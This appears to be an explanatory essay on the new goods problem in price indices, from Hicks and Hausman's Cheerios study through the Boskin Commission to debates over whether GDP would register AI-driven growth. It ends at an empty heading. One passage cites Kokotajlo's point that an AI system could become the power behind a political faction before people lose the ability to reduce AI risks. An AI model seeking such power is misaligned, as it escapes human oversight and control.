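# The new goods problem in price indices, and whether GDP would register an AI transformation

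## Putting a price on goods that did not exist before, 1940–1999

The new goods problem makes inflation, and therefore economic growth, hard to measure. Statistical agencies track prices by comparing what the same goods cost at two dates. A good that first went on sale between those dates has no earlier price, so the comparison misses whatever buyers gained from its arrival. Alfred Marshall discussed the problem in 1887. It now bears on a dispute over whether gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, would register a transformation of the economy by AI. The dispute involves two logically independent claims. One is that statisticians mismeasure real GDP when new goods arrive, and the other is that even a perfectly measured real GDP can stop tracking technological progress and living standards.

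GDP adds up a year's spending on final goods and services. Spending can rise because people buy more or because prices go up. Economists separate the two by dividing spending by a price index (or deflator), which tracks the price of a set of goods over time. The result is real GDP. Suppose spending rises from $1,000 to $1,060 while the price index goes from 100 to 102. Real output in the second year is 1,060 / 1.02, or $1,039 in first-year prices, and growth is 3.9 percent. If prices actually rose by only 1 percent, real output was about $1,050 and growth was 5 percent. Each percentage point by which an agency overstates inflation lowers measured growth by about a point. Groshen, Moyer and colleagues give the same warning about output and productivity figures in *How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases from Quality Change*. Erica Groshen used to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics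 (BLS), which compiles the US consumer price index (CPI).

Real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. An economy that spends 80 percent of its money on bread and 20 percent on computers grows by 6.8 percent if bread output rises by 1 percent and computer output by 30 percent. If computer prices then fall so far that computers make up only 15 percent of spending, the same two growth rates give 5.4 percent. An agency that kept using first-year prices would report 8.1 percent, because it would still value each computer at its old, higher price. To avoid this, statisticians use chain-weighting, which updates the spending shares every period and links the resulting growth rates.

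Chain-weighting does not help with a good that has no earlier price. Imagine a device that goes on sale at $500 and that the agency notices three years later, when it costs $300. The agency links it in by taking $300 as the starting point and counting only later changes. If the price is $294 a month later, the device contributes a 2 percent fall, scaled by its weight. The drop from $500 to $300 never enters the index. The index also misses the gain from the launch itself, when people who could not have bought the device at any price became able to buy it for $500. Faster linking would capture the price drop but not the gain from the launch. The AI price index in *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) has the same gap, because it adds each new performance tier of AI models only in the month after the tier's launch.

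### The reservation price

No one can observe a price for a good that is not on sale, so in 1940 the British economist John Hicks suggested using the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. Economists now call this the reservation price. A year later Erwin Rothbarth worked out related mathematics for wartime rationing. A household on a sugar ration buys what it would have chosen freely at some higher price, which Rothbarth called the virtual price. A good that is not yet on sale is like a good with a ration of zero, so its virtual price and its reservation price are the same.

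With that price in hand, an economist can build a cost-of-living index, which measures the change in income a person needs to stay equally well off when prices and available goods change. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the demand curve for the new good and find the price at which demand falls to zero.
2. Work out *y*, the least income that gives the household its present level of utility with the good on sale at its actual price.
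3. Work out *y\**, the least income that gives the same utility with the good at its reservation price, which is to say without it.

The ratio *y\*/y* measures the good's effect on the cost of living. If a household spends $1,000 and would need $1,010 to be as well off without the good, the good's arrival cut the household's cost of living by about 1 percent.

The extra $10 closely approximates the household's consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay for the good minus what they paid. Suppose a product sells 100 units at $10, and demand falls along a straight line to zero at $20. The most eager buyer would have paid almost $20, the buyer in the middle $15, and the last buyer $10. Their gains form a triangle 100 units wide and $10 high, with an area of $500, or half of the $1,000 they spent.

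In *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, Hausman (2003) calculates the triangle as half of spending on the good divided by the price elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent). If the elasticity in the example were 5 instead of 1, the surplus would be $100. A high elasticity means that buyers have close substitutes and lose little if the product vanishes. The method needs a price to start from, so it cannot value free services, and later researchers used surveys to value those.

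Jerry Hausman, an econometrician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did more than anyone to quantify the theory. He considered the omission of new goods more serious than the better-known substitution bias, which arises when an index does not account for shoppers switching away from goods whose prices have risen. For a small price change, substitution bias depends on the square of the change, so it is close to zero. The bias from a new good depends on the quantity people buy multiplied by the gap between the reservation price and the actual price, which can be large.

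### Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios

The best-known case in Hausman (1996), *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, is Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. Hausman chose it because it seemed likely to add very little, since the company already sold plain Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios. Between 1980 and 1992, American manufacturers had added about 190 new cereal brands to some 160 existing ones, and had withdrawn more than half of the new ones. If shoppers valued even Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, new varieties in general might matter.

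Hausman had supermarket checkout data for seven metropolitan areas, covering 137 weeks from January 1990 to August 1992. He modelled demand at three levels: households' total purchases of cereal, the division of those purchases among adult, child and family cereals, and the choice of brand within each segment. The family segment had nine brands. Hausman used the data to estimate how closely any two of them compete, so that Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios could be a near substitute for Honey-Nut Cheerios and a poor one for corn flakes. He estimated an elasticity of 0.9 for cereal as a whole and about 2.2 for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, the new brand.

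To estimate a demand curve, an economist needs price changes caused by changes in cost, because shops may also raise prices when a product is popular. Hausman used a brand's prices in other cities to isolate these changes. He reasoned that ingredient costs and factory wages affect prices everywhere at once, while promotions are local, so price changes shared across cities must reflect costs.

Timothy Bresnahan of Stanford, in a comment printed with Hausman's study, attacked this assumption. A national advertising campaign or a fad shifts demand in every city in the same month. Prices in other cities then reflect the same shock, so the estimated demand curve is too steep and the surplus too large. Bresnahan granted that the model was flexible enough within segments. But a reader who thinks that cereal companies run successful national campaigns, and that retailers hear about them in advance,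 has no reason to trust the estimated slope. Hausman's partial defence was that supermarkets may set their weekly prices without regard to that week's demand, in which case the problem does not arise. The study contains no direct test for national shocks. Bresnahan's objection is a good one, but it establishes only the direction of the error, not its size.

Hausman estimated that Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which sold for an average of $3.48 a pound, had a reservation price of $7.14, with a standard error of $1.33. No shop had ever charged close to $7.14, so the estimate depends on extending the demand curve well beyond the data. A straight line from the observed point put the reservation price between $5.55 and $5.94, which is a lower bound if the true curve bows inward. The consumer surplus came to $32,268 a week in the average city, or $78.1 million a year for the United States, about 31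 cents per person.

Hausman later offered a reason to expect gains of this kind. A cereal company spends $20 million to $40 million on advertising and promotion in a brand's first year, and it can recover the money only if it sells well above cost. That requires demand that is not too elastic, and such demand also produces consumer surplus. With a straight demand curve, the expected surplus is at least half of the launch cost. The argument supports some gain, but hardly $78 million every year. Hausman also acknowledged that part of a new brand's profit may come from business taken from rivals, so society as a whole may not be better off.

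Hausman also adjusted for the prices of General Mills's other cereals. Before 1989, a shopper put off by a higher price for Honey-Nut Cheerios might have switched to a Kellogg cereal. Afterwards, some of those shoppers would pick Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios instead, and General Mills would keep their money. He calculated that this let the company add just under 8 cents a pound to the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios and about 1 cent to plain Cheerios. Buyers of those two brands lost $4,605 a week in the average city, which reduces the national gain to $66.8 million a year. Bresnahan thought this adjustment was mistaken as well, because Hausman held the prices of Kellogg and the other rivals fixed. A new competitor normally pushes rivals' prices down, and in a simple case with linear demand and a firm that sells two products, even the effect on the firm's own prices cancels out. The adjustment behind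 the $66.8 million figure may therefore go in the wrong direction.

Hausman then extended his analysis from one brand to the whole cereal index. Brands less than ten years old accounted for about 25 percent of cereal consumption. He argued that if each of these brands had a reservation price of twice its actual price, an index that ignored their arrival would be about 25 percent too high, or 20 percent after the pricing adjustment. He called some of the assumptions behind this estimate "perhaps unrealistic".

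Hausman's arithmetic also overstates the surplus. He multiplied the market share by the whole gap between reservation price and actual price, as though every buyer had been willing to pay $7, but the surplus is only the area under the demand curve and above the actual price. The following check uses his figures, but he did not report the result. Weekly sales of Cheerios in the average city were 93,738 pounds at $2.644, or about $248,000, and Cheerios had 21.62 percent of the family segment. The segment was worth about $1.15 million a week, and Apple-Cinnamon's 6.19 percent of it about $71,000. The same steps starting from Honey-Nut Cheerios give about $70,000. A surplus of $32,268 is about 46 percent of that spending, whereas the 25 percent figure requires a surplus of roughly 100 percent of spending. At 46 percent, the cereal index would be 11 or 12 percent too high, or about 10 percent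 after the pricing adjustment.

The Fisher index, a standard formula, gives nearly the same answer. It is the geometric mean of two price indexes, one weighted by the old quantities and one by the new. Brands that did not yet exist have no weight in the first index, so they do not affect it. The second index, using Hausman's reservation price, gives an overstatement of 25 percent. The Fisher index therefore implies an overstatement of just under 12 percent.

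Spread over ten years, that is still about 1 percent a year, a large bias for an ordinary grocery product. The true figure could be lower, because other new brands may have faced flatter demand curves than this unusually successful one. It could also be higher, because new brands partly substitute for one another, so losing all of them would hurt shoppers more than the sum of the losses from removing each one separately.

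### How much depends on the shape of the curve

No one observes demand near the reservation price, so the shape of the demand curve there depends on the equation the economist chooses. Hausman showed how much this choice matters by fitting a second model to the same cereal data. It assumed a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which theorists like because a single number describes how readily buyers swap any product for any other. It treats Shredded Wheat and Honey-Nut Cheerios as equally good replacements for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. The CES curve never touches the price axis, so the reservation price is infinite. The estimated surplus is still finite, but it was about three times the $78.1 million estimate, which Hausman considered unrealistically high.

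Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, worked out the difference in general. Let *s* be the new good's share of total spending and *σ* the elasticity of demand. Under a constant-elasticity curve the surplus, as a fraction of total spending, is *s*/(*σ* − 1), provided that *σ* is greater than 1. Under a straight line with the same slope at the observed point it is *s*/(2*σ*). For a good with 10 percent of spending, the two formulas give:

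| Elasticity of demand | Surplus, constant-elasticity curve (% of spending) | Surplus, straight line (% of spending) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The constant-elasticity figure is always more than twice the other. The ratio is largest for distinctive products with low elasticities, and these products matter most here.

The gap can be even wider with real data. Diewert and Feenstra took sales of 19 frozen juice products in one grocery store and fitted both a CES model and a more flexible quadratic one. Two of the products first appeared in the ninth month. They raised shoppers' utility by 0.83 percent according to the CES model and by 0.13 percent according to the quadratic model, a sixfold difference. The shape of the demand curves explains a factor of about two. The other factor of three arises because the estimated elasticity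 of demand for the products was about three times as high in the quadratic model, which has many more parameters. Diewert and Feenstra still thought the CES method was more practical for a statistical agency, since it requires estimating only one number. An agency that adopted it would start counting the gains from new goods, but would probably overstate them.

### Mobile phones

Cereal is a hard test because the new product is so like the old ones. The mobile phone was plainly new, and the BLS added to the problem by being slow to include it. Commercial service began in Chicago in late 1983, but the BLS did not add it to the CPI until about 15 years later, when Americans had some 55 million cellular phones. In *New Products and Price Indices*, Hausman recounts that adding it in February 1998 left the CPI unchanged, because the BLS recorded no difference in price from the month before. He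 estimates that the delay made the index miss about half of the fall in cellular prices. Adding it in 1988 would have cut the loss to about a quarter, but the index would still have missed the gain from the launch itself.

Hausman (1999), in *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, estimated how much the omission of cellular service biased the official index of telecommunications prices, using prices he had collected from cellular companies in the 30 largest metropolitan areas. In the 1997 working paper, the official index rose by 1.02 percent a year from 1988, while a corrected index that included cellular service fell by 1.28 percent a year. Economists, including Korinek and McKelvey, still quote the difference of 2.3 percentage points a year. For the journal version, Hausman extended the data to 1997 and lowered the estimate to between 0.8 and 1.9 points. At the upper end, an official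 rise of 1.1 percent a year becomes a fall of 0.8 percent.

His estimates of the surplus varied more. NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* (1997), a summary of the working paper, gives a conservative estimate of about $24 billion for 1996, roughly what subscribers spent on the service. Hausman (1997), a paper on telecommunications regulation, puts the gain at about $50 billion a year. Much of the difficulty again comes from the shape of the demand curve. A surplus equal to spending implies an elasticity of about 0.5 under the straight-line formula, but a constant-elasticity curve with that elasticity gives no finite surplus.

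Even after 1998, cellular service had little weight in the CPI. In December 1999 the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave it 0.05 percent of the index, compared with 1.14 percent for long-distance calls, because it based the weights on household spending in 1993–95. Yet cellular revenue had reached about a third of long-distance revenue by 1996, although some of both came from businesses, whose spending the CPI excludes. By December 2011 the Bureau gave wireless service 1.48 percent and land lines 0.95 percent.

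All telephone services made up about 2.3 percent of the CPI at the end of 1999. At that weight, a bias of 2.3 points a year in telephone prices adds only about 0.05 points to overall inflation, and Hausman's revised range adds between 0.02 and 0.04. A large bias in the whole index would require many such products, along with unrecorded improvements in existing ones. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists reporting to the US Senate, tried to estimate their combined effect.

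## Quality change, the Boskin Commission and the productivity slowdown, 1961–2019

Existing products change too. When a shop replaces one computer with a faster one that costs 10 percent more, the BLS has to decide how much of the increase is inflation and how much reflects the extra speed. Sometimes it can use a market price for the improvement. American car makers once sold automatic transmission as a $200 option, so when it became standard equipment, statisticians could subtract $200 from the increase in the car's price. But most improvements are gradual and are not sold separately.

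### Hedonic indexes

A hedonic index uses a regression to put a price on such improvements. An economist collects the prices and characteristics of many models on sale at the same time and estimates how price varies with each characteristic. Andrew Court, an economist in the car industry, published the idea in 1939. Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, revived it for a review of federal price statistics. His equation has the form

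ln *p* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *u*

where *p* is a model's price, the *x*'s are characteristics such as horsepower and weight, and *u* covers everything else. Each coefficient gives, approximately, the proportional increase in price that goes with one more unit of a characteristic when the others stay the same.

Suppose that among last year's computers, each extra gigabyte of memory added 0.02 to the natural logarithm of the price, and each extra point on a speed test added 0.05. A manufacturer now replaces a $1,000 model with one that has 8 more gigabytes and scores 3 points higher, and charges $1,100. The improvements add 8 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.31 to the logarithm, which multiplies the price by e^0.31, or about 1.363. A computer like the new one would therefore have cost about $1,363 last year. The new model's price is 19 percent below that, although it is 10 percent above the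 old model's price.

Griliches applied the method to the list prices of American four-door sedans from 1937, 1950 and 1954–1960. Among 1960 models, an extra 10 horsepower was associated with a 1.2 percent higher price, and an extra 100 pounds of weight with a 1.4 percent higher price. A handful of such variables usually explained at least 90 percent of the variation in the logarithm of price. The average list price rose by 18.7 percent between 1954 and 1960. With characteristics held constant, the rise was only 2.3 percent, which Griliches could not distinguish from zero.

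Griliches's results for longer periods depended heavily on which year's coefficients he used, because horsepower became much cheaper over time. The CPI for new cars rose by 161 percent between 1937 and 1960. He attributed about three-fourths of that rise to better quality when he valued the improvements at early prices, and about one-third when he valued them at late prices.

The coefficients also need careful interpretation, because one feature can stand in for others. In 1960, power steering as standard equipment was associated with a 22 percent higher price, far more than the equipment cost, because mostly luxury cars had it. Weight stood in for size and comfort, so if manufacturers had switched to an aluminium alloy that halved the weight of every car, the regression would have wrongly shown a loss of quality. Griliches thought that statisticians would notice such a change, but he did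 not yet recommend the method for routine use.

The method has a deeper limitation with new goods, because the regression has no coefficient for a characteristic that no earlier model had. The calculation above treats one new computer as a perfect substitute for 1.36 old ones. That is reasonable if last year's buyers could have had the same speed and memory by paying for a bigger model. It makes no sense for the first mobile phone, because no improvement in a landline's sound quality lets its owner make calls from a train. Griliches restricted his method to products that differ "only quantitatively" from those already on sale. For other products, it can adjust for the familiar characteristics, but valuing the new one requires something like Hausman's reservation price.

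Computers suit the method well, since each generation mostly offers more of what the last one had. Ellen Dulberger compared two indexes for computing equipment that used the same sample of prices from 1972 to 1984. *Final Report of the Advisory Commission to Study the Consumer Price Index* (Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues, 1996) reports that the hedonic index fell 9 percentage points a year faster than the other, which simply linked in new models. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, adopted a hedonic computer index in the mid-1980s. The BLS used one for personal computers in its producer price index by 1991 and in the CPI from 1998, and added televisions to the CPI's hedonic programme in 1999. These dates come from *The Boskin Commission Report*, a retrospective by Gordon, a member of the commission. Hedonic adjustment had a very small effect on the overall CPI, because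 households spent little of their budgets on computers or televisions.

Hedonic adjustment can also raise measured inflation. Gordon applied it to women's dresses in Sears catalogues from 1914 to 1988. The hedonic index rose 2.9 points a year faster than an index that compared only identical dresses, because Sears tended to raise prices when it changed models.

### Two centuries of artificial light

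Small errors build up over several changes of technology. The economist William Nordhaus demonstrated this with lighting, whose output can be measured in lumen-hours (one lumen of light for one hour) whatever the source. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, and a modern bulb almost 100 times as many. To measure early technologies, he burned 20 pounds of wood and lit a Roman oil lamp in front of a light meter, as BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts.

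An official index would follow the prices of what people buy to make light. When households move from candles to kerosene and then to electricity, the agency links in each new fuel and misses the gain from the switch, where much of the progress occurs. Measured this way, the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, but *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) reports that it fell more than a hundredfold in cents per lumen-hour.

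Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, concluded that traditional indexes had overstated the growth of lighting prices by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, or 3.6 to 3.9 percent a year over 192 years. The official indexes rose three- to fivefold, which implies that the true price fell about 300-fold. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, by 2000 lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, and the average person used 6,500 times as much of it.

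Even the lumen-hour leaves out some of the improvement, since electric light is also cleaner and safer than a flame. But lighting is an extreme case, and its error shouldn't be applied to the whole economy. Gordon calculated that if the error had been even 1.5 percent a year since 1569, the median income in that year would have been $5.60 in modern prices, enough for 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day and nothing else. The painter Pieter Bruegel, who died that year, showed well-fed people in solid houses, so the overall bias must have been much smaller for most of the time since, or even negative.

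### The Boskin Commission

The size of the bias became a political question in the 1990s because so much public money depended on it. Slightly under a third of US federal spending, mostly pensions, rose automatically with the CPI, and so did the income tax brackets. In January 1995 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the index was biased upward by perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 percent a year (Hulten 1997, *Quality Change in the CPI*). That June the Senate Finance Committee appointed a commission of five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin, to investigate. The other members were Dulberger, Gordon, Griliches and Dale Jorgenson.

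They reported in December 1996 that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. On the Congressional Budget Office's projections, a bias of that size would add $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006. The estimate had four parts:

| Source of bias | What the BLS did | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between categories | Kept weights fixed when shoppers switched, for example, from beef to chicken | 0.15 |
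| Substitution within categories | Ignored switches between close alternatives, such as two kinds of apple | 0.25 |
| New outlets | Assumed that lower prices at discount stores reflected worse service | 0.10 |
| New products and quality change | Added new products late and missed improvements | 0.60 |
| Total | | 1.10 |

The commission had no research budget, so it pooled existing studies, many of them by BLS economists. It divided the CPI into 27 categories and assigned each a bias from quality change and new products. Where no study existed, the members extrapolated from related products or used their own judgement. They supposed, for instance, that shoppers would pay 10 percent more for the variety and convenience of a modern supermarket than for what was available 30 years earlier, or about 0.3 percent a year for most food eaten at home. They assigned eight categories a bias of zero.

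A few of these judgements account for much of the total. Doctors' and hospital services made up 5.7 percent of the index, and the commission put their bias at 3 percent a year, which contributes 0.17 points, more than a quarter of the 0.6. The evidence for this was fairly good. One study of heart attacks found that the cost of the inputs to treatment rose by 3.3 percent a year between 1983 and 1994, while an index that allowed for patients' longer lives fell by 1.1 percent a year. A study of cataract surgery found a similar gap. The commission had much less evidence for housing. It assumed that flats had improved by 10 percent per square foot over 40 years, and the resulting bias of 0.25 percent a year contributes another 0.07 points because housing has a large weight.

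The 0.6 points include little of what Hicks and Hausman were trying to measure. The commission accepted their approach in principle but did not estimate consumer surplus. It mainly counted improvements that the BLS had missed and price falls that happened before the BLS added a product to the index. Video recorders, for example, fell from $1,000 in the late 1970s to $200 in the mid-1980s, but the BLS did not add them until 1987. Gordon later called new products the area where the commission's estimate was most likely to be too low.

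Not all of the 1.1 points carried over to GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the CPI's component indexes to deflate consumer spending, so errors within a component pass into real GDP. But the bureau combines the components with a Fisher index, which largely removes the 0.15 points for substitution between categories. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so the remaining 0.95 points would lower measured growth by roughly 0.6 points a year. This conversion is rough because the national accounts weight some products very differently from the CPI. Medical care, for example, was 16 percent of consumption in the national accounts and 7.4 percent of the CPI.

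### Critics and later estimates

Few economists disputed the substitution estimates. The argument was about quality, and the BLS's main reply was that it already adjusted for quality change on a large scale. Moulton and Moses (1997), who both worked at the BLS, calculated in *Addressing the Quality Change Issue in the Consumer Price Index* that the bureau's treatment of replaced products had lowered CPI inflation by 1.76 percentage points in 1995. They still praised the commission's category-by-category approach as a sensible way to assess the bias.

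Gordon replied that 1.65 of the 1.76 points came from linking. About one in three products in the CPI sample disappears during a year, and the BLS has to substitute another, perhaps a larger pot of yogurt or a raincoat in a different colour. When it links the new product in, it treats the difference in price as a difference in quality without checking. Without the few cases in which the implied difference in quality exceeded 100 percent, the total adjustment shrank to 0.3 points. Gordon also pointed out that the commission had mostly compared the CPI with independent price data, so any bias it found that way remained after the BLS had made its adjustments.

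This reply works for appliances or medical care, but less well for food, where the commission added its own allowance for quality to the official figures. Linking can also overstate or understate quality change. If a manufacturer raises its price when it brings out a new model, linking may count inflation as an improvement in quality. Gordon's later research suggested that this had happened with clothing for decades, and that the CPI had also understated rents. He concluded that the commission should have put the bias from quality and new products at 0.4 points instead of 0.6.

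Some critics questioned the commission's aim. The BLS had maintained for decades that the CPI was not a cost-of-living index, and the commission's first recommendation was that it should become one. The question divided the expert panel for the National Academies' report *At What Price* (2002). Some members agreed with the commission, while others preferred a cost-of-goods index, which tracks the price of a fixed basket without considering preferences. On the second view, the mobile phone made people better off when it arrived but did not lower any price, so that gain was correctly left out of the CPI. Both approaches require quality adjustment, because products keep disappearing from the basket and their replacements are seldom identical.

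The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) meanwhile fixed some of the problems. From January 1999 it used geometric means to combine prices within categories covering about 61 percent of consumer spending, which lowered CPI inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year. As the BLS explained in its response to the commission, the formula is exact if shoppers keep the same spending shares when relative prices change. The BLS also began updating category weights every two years instead of about once a decade.

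Later estimates of the bias were only a little lower than the commission's. In *Measurement Error in the Consumer Price Index*, Lebow and Rudd (2001) put it at 0.6 points a year, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.2, and attributed about half to quality change and new products. They raised the figure to about 0.9 in the version published in 2003. Gordon estimated 0.8 points for the mid-2000s, or at least 1.0 with an allowance for new products and longer lives. He raised the estimate for substitution between categories because a new chain-weighted version of the CPI rose 0.38 points a year more slowly than the standard one between 2000 and 2006. Brent Moulton, who had defended the BLS in 1997, put the bias at 0.85 points in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (2018). The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because these economists drew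 on many of the same studies and filled the gaps with judgement.

### The productivity slowdown after 2004

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones and social networks spread during the second period, and some economists suspected that the statistics were missing what digital technology produced. Their suspicion is the closest precedent for the claim that GDP could fail to register AI.

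A bias of 0.85 points a year does not explain the slowdown, however. If the statistics missed 0.8 points of growth a year in both periods, true growth fell from 3.6 percent to 2.1 percent, which is still a slowdown of 1.5 points. A constant error of this size would make the level of output about 9 percent too low after 11 years, but it would not affect the change in growth between the periods. Boskin and colleagues made the same point about inflation, noting that with a bias of 1 point, a measured rise from 3 to 5 percent is really a rise from 2 to 4 percent. To explain the slowdown, the annual error would have to be 1.5 points larger in the second period than in the first. An acceleration caused by AI would likewise show up in the statistics unless the error grew along with it.

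In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson asked whether the error could have grown that much. Had productivity kept growing at its earlier rate, the United States would have produced at least $3 trillion more in 2015, far more than existing estimates of the consumer surplus from internet technologies. Productivity also slowed in dozens of other countries, and it did not slow more in those that produced or used more digital technology. He also found that, because the industries that make and service digital technology are a small part of the economy, they would have to have grown several times faster than the data showed to account for even a modest share of the missing output. If an industry produces 5 percent of output, the error in its annual growth rate has to increase by 30 percentage points to add 1.5 points to the error for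 the whole economy.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that official indexes understated the fall in the prices of computers and communications equipment, and that for some products the error had grown. But the United States had also come to import much more of this equipment. If statisticians overstate the price of an imported computer, they understate both real investment and real imports, and the two errors cancel in GDP. Mismeasurement of hardware prices therefore lowered measured productivity growth more before 2004 than afterwards, and correcting it made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse. The three economists agreed that consumers gained a great deal from smartphones, internet searches and social networks, but argued that most of that gain came from how people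 used their own time outside the market, which GDP is not meant to measure.

In *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found a larger, less obvious error. When a product disappears, statisticians often assume that its price would have changed like the prices of surviving products. But many products disappear because a competitor has introduced something better, and the assumption misses that improvement. Aghion and his co-authors inferred the missing growth from market shares, since survivors lose sales when new producers offer better value. The missing growth is approximately the percentage fall in the survivors' market share divided by *σ* − 1, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between products. They set *σ* at 4, so a fall of 1.5 percent a year implies 0.5 percentage points of missing growth. An elasticity of 3 would give 0.75 points,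 so the level of the estimate is quite uncertain.

"Missing Growth from Creative Destruction" (Aghion et al., 2019) used the market shares of new and surviving business establishments to estimate that the statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013. Much of the missing growth came from retailing, hotels and restaurants, where chains were opening new outlets. It rose from 0.48 points a year in 1996–2005 to 0.65 in 2006–2013, while measured productivity growth fell by about 1.7 points. The increase therefore accounts for about a tenth of the measured slowdown.

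## Would explosive growth show up in real GDP? The argument from 2018 to 2026

Some AI forecasters have used output growth to define their terms. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of slow AI "takeoff", where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Under his definition, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. If real GDP can fail to reflect a transformation, applying either definition can give the wrong answer.

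Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) objected that growth might speed up too late to warn of the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might still be the power behind a political faction. Kokotajlo drew a parallel with European powers, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world output started to grow much faster only around 1850. He didn't put much weight on the analogy. His objection would apply even if price indexes were perfect and real GDP measured output correctly. Other writers have asked whether real GDP would surge even after AI had transformed production.

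### Goods that become too cheap to matter

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that explosive growth might not show up in real GDP. US real GDP had grown about sixfold since 1960, yet the electronics on an ordinary desk would have cost hundreds of times an average income in 1960, if anyone could have made them. He attributed this gap to goods losing their weight in real GDP when their prices collapse.

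Suppose an economy produces three units of apples and three of brass, and both sell for $1 a unit. A new process cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people now buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output has tripled at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but has grown by only 36 percent at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. Wentworth concluded that real GDP mostly tracks the production of things that technology has not transformed. Its smooth growth since 1960 is therefore almost no evidence about whether an AI takeoff would be smooth, because real GDP would come to reflect the production of whatever AI had not made cheap.

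The United States stopped using the prices of a single year in 1996, when it adopted chain-weighting. A Fisher index, which uses both sets of prices, shows output doubling in the example. Wentworth knew about the change but thought his conclusion still held, since a booming industry adds to chained growth for only a few years before falling prices shrink its weight. But its weight shrinks only if purchases rise by a smaller factor than the price falls. Brass became ten times cheaper and people bought five times as much, so its share of spending fell from a half to a third. If they had bought ten times as much, its share would have stayed at a half, and the next collapse in its price would have counted as much as the first. Wentworth's argument therefore depends on how quickly people stop wanting more of a good as it gets cheaper.

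Wentworth also suggested that output at 1960 prices would better show how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Philip Trammell, an economist now at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed in the discussion below his essay, Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. He argued that if someone found a cheap way to make caviar and invented a car that ran on it, output at this year's prices might grow enormously, but the world would look much the same.

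### Automation followed by slow growth

Trammell's essay describes an economy in which GDP eventually grows more slowly after full automation than before it. People's utility from *x*₁ units of good 1 and *x*₂ units of good 2 is ln(*x*₁) + *x*₂. An extra unit of good 1 adds about 1/*x*₁ to utility, so it is worth less the more of it people have, while an extra unit of good 2 always adds 1. Growth compounds continuously, and people consume everything they produce.

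1. At first only good 1 exists. Its output grows by 2 percent a year, and so does real GDP. In year 0, *x*₁ reaches 1.
2. A technological advance in year 0 automates all existing production and also makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same to make, and productivity in both grows by 30 percent a year. More of good 1 would now be worth less than good 2, so all the additional capacity goes into good 2. Real GDP grows by 30 percent a year. By year 14, people consume 1 unit of good 1 and about 66 units of good 2.
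3. From year 14, productivity in good 1 grows by 100 percent a year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the output of good 1 doubles, its relative price halves, so it keeps the same 1/67 of spending. Real GDP grows by 100/67, or 1.5 percent a year.

The output of good 1 now more than doubles every year and everyone is better off than ever, yet real GDP grows more slowly than it did before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, growth would have gone from 2 percent to 30 percent and then to 100 percent. The following figures, which Trammell did not report, carry his assumptions forward to year 24:

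| | With good 2 | Without good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth after year 14 | 1.5% a year | 100% a year |
| Real GDP in year 24 (year 0 = 1) | 78 | 1.5 million |
| Utility in year 24 | 76 | 14 |

People are much worse off in the economy with about 19,000 times the real GDP. But the growth rates are correct. After year 14, another year of progress in good 1 adds 1 to utility in both economies. That is a small gain for people who already have 66 units of good 2, so it raises their real GDP by 1.5 percent, while the same gain raises real GDP by 100 percent in the economy where good 1 is the only good.

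Trammell stresses that the example does not depend on the usual mismeasurement of new goods. Good 2 enters at its reservation price, where people buy none of it, so the statistics miss no consumer surplus. An agency that recorded every price and quantity perfectly would still report 1.5 percent, so real GDP fails to track living standards in this economy even without measurement error.

### Homothetic preferences and the order of events

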